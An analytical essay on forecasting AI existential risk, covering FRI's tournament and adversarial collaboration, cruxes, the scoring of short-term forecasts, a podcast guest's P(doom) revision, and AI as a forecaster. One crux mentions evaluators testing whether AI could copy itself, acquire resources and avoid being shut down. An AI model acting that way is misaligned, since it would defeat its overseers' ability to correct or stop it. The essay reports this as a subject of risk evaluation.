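Even the small fall in the worried participants' estimates mostly had causes other than the sceptics' arguments. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates. Three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, another had come to think that AI might take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five became more worried and four less, not counting one who only corrected a typing error.

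The project defined an existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that left people numerous and prosperous would not count, although Carlsmith's calculation would include it if the loss of power were bad enough. So the project's figures are not directly comparable with his.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The disagreement also wasn't mainly about the next few years. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change someone's estimate for 2100. They chose 33 for quick forecasts and studied four in more depth.

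Suppose a worried participant's estimate is 25 percent, and her crux is whether some reassuring event will happen by 2030, which she thinks is 20 percent likely. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. Weighted by their chances, the two figures average 25 percent, as they should, because someone who expects to be less worried on average in 2030 should be less worried already. Rosenberg and colleagues use these numbers to illustrate a fairly informative question, yet the most likely outcome would move her estimate by less than five points.

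One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if a group found this, and worried participants would become less worried if none did. For a typical pair with one member from each side, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

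Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people would take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it could also slow everyone down if each member of a group waits for the others to change their minds first.

The two sides' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad over the next thousand years, and the worried participants saw a 40 percent chance. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median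 sceptic didn't expect this until 2450.

The worried participants and the sceptics still disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asking about an outcome slightly less extreme than extinction did not reduce the disagreement much. The worried participants put the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity before 2100 at 32 percent, and the sceptics put it at 1 percent.

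These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see an AI do something dangerous first. Two people can give a probability for every step of an argument and still disagree about how much weight that kind of argument should have.

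These results are discouraging for anyone who expects numbers to settle the debate. But neither project had a comparison group that argued without numbers, and such a group might have converged even less. The numbers did help to locate the disagreement, much of which was about timing.

### Checking the short-term forecasts

These estimates are all old. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the adversarial collaboration began just after GPT-4 came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been settled, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the participants did.

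Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI's actual results on three language model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
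| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts had expected it in 2030. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two groups equally about the speed of AI progress should have become about 79 percent confident in the experts after the Olympiad result, since 8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 2.3) is about 0.79. The other three results also favor the experts, but they add less evidence than they seem to because the same AI progress produced all four.

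Across all the settled questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did on both AI and hydrogen, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Climate technology experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

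The results are also weak evidence of who is right about extinction. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk, partly because the groups differed so little in accuracy. Someone could also correctly predict that AI would soon win mathematics medals but be wrong that it would cause human extinction. Still, sceptics who relied on progress being slow have less support for their view, and the tournament's figure of 0.38 percent is not a reliable guide to what superforecasters think now.

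### A guest who changed his estimate

People sometimes change their numbers in an argument. In *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, a 2025 episode of his programme, Shapira interviewed Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University. By the end, Robins had raised his P(doom) from about 3 percent to about 8 percent.

Robins had worked through Shapira's list of 11 reasons why AI might not destroy humanity, such as powerful AI not coming soon or intelligence leading to moral goodness. He gave each a probability and combined them into a P(doom) of 38 percent. He then lowered this figure by multiplying it by three factors for outside evidence. He revised these factors at the end.

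| Reason for lowering the estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of doom were wrong | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Superforecasters think the risk is low | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Insiders at AI companies and in government seem unworried | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| All three multiplied together | 0.09 | 0.224 |
| Resulting P(doom), starting from 38% | 3.4% | 8.5% |

Most of the change came from the superforecaster factor. Doubling it alone would have brought the total to nearly 7 percent. Robins had relied on a figure of 0.12 percent, which was the final median of the sceptics in FRI's 2023 project, but he took it to be the average among a group of superforecasters. The organisers had recruited those sceptics because their estimates were low. The superforecasters in the larger tournament gave a figure three times as high, so he had good reason to weaken this factor.

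Shapira instead told Robins that a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 32 percent, and that many of the very low estimates dated from before ChatGPT. Robins replied that he would want to read the Samotsvety forecast first, but he had doubled the factor by the end of the conversation.

On the first factor, Shapira argued that people would see a long record of failed prophecies whether or not humanity was about to die out, so the record was not evidence either way. Robins agreed that he had been wrong to treat it as Bayesian evidence, but raised the factor only from 0.75 to 0.8. If he had accepted the argument completely, he would have removed the factor, and his total would have been nearly 11 percent. On the third factor, Shapira read out praise from former national security officials for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the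 danger. The praise impressed Robins, but publishers don't print the opinions of officials who were unmoved, so it doesn't show what such officials thought of the book in general.

Robins also misapplied his multipliers, which he called Bayes factors. He multiplied a probability by them, but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds of a hypothesis. A probability of 38 percent is odds of 0.38 to 0.62, or about 0.61. Multiplying those odds by 0.09 and converting back to a probability gives 5 percent before the conversation, and using 0.224 instead gives 12 percent after it. Shapira compared the jump from 3 to 8 percent to one from 50 to more than 90, but the same change in the odds would take someone from 50 percent to only about 74.

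Robins said he could be argued down from 30 percent to 20 or even 15 on whether intelligence leads to moral goodness, but he wanted to hear from someone who believed it does before committing to a lower figure. His final estimate does not include this reduction. He had also cut his estimate that AI would be aligned with human interests by default from 40 to 15 percent before Shapira made any arguments to him. He made that change in the three weeks before the interview, after reading a paper by Anthropic that reported experimental results on misbehaviour in AI systems.

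As with Carlsmith's premises, a critic could attack the parts of the estimate one at a time. But this case is very weak evidence that doing so usually works. Robins chose to come on the programme, and Shapira, who campaigns to make people more worried about AI, chose the title. Shapira also called it one of the biggest changes of mind he had seen on the show, so most of his other guests had presumably moved less. Nobody argued the other side, so the conversation was more like a consultancy than a debate, and no one knows the right answer.

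It is unclear how much Robins changed his mind. He had said his P(doom) could reasonably be anywhere from 0.1 percent to 80 or 90 percent, and the difference between 3 and 8 percent is small compared with that range. After announcing the new total, he said his gut feeling was still about 5 percent. He also thought people at 1, 5 or 15 percent should support largely similar policies, such as public funding for safety research and better security at AI companies.

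### Forecasters who need no audience

Forecasting lets AI show good judgement without persuading anybody. Entrants in a tournament state probabilities, which are scored against what happens. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who gives it 60 percent scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Explaining a forecast more fluently or with more claims doesn't change the score.

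FRI's results suggest that outscoring people would not always take much intelligence. On the 38 settled questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed current trends would continue. This was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. An AI forecaster therefore has to beat both people and those algorithms before we can infer much about its reasoning from its score.

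Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between superforecasters and experts. So an AI could beat most individual forecasters and still lose to their median. The AI could also take the median of many of its own forecasts, but this would help only if its errors varied between attempts.

A fair contest would use events that happen after the AI's training ends, since otherwise it might remember the answer. It would also hide other people's forecasts from the AI, or at least check whether the AI improved on them, because it could easily score well by copying a well-informed crowd. And it would need many questions over several seasons, because even if 500 equally good forecasters enter a tournament, one of them will come first by luck.

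An AI that passed such tests would deserve some trust on points in a debate that can soon be checked, such as whether free buses would raise passenger numbers next year. It might still be unable to answer objections, because a forecaster can be accurate without being able to explain the forecast. Its P(doom) would deserve little extra weight, because accuracy about the next few years was almost unrelated to beliefs about 2100 among FRI's participants, and nobody yet knows whether an AI's record would be a better guide.
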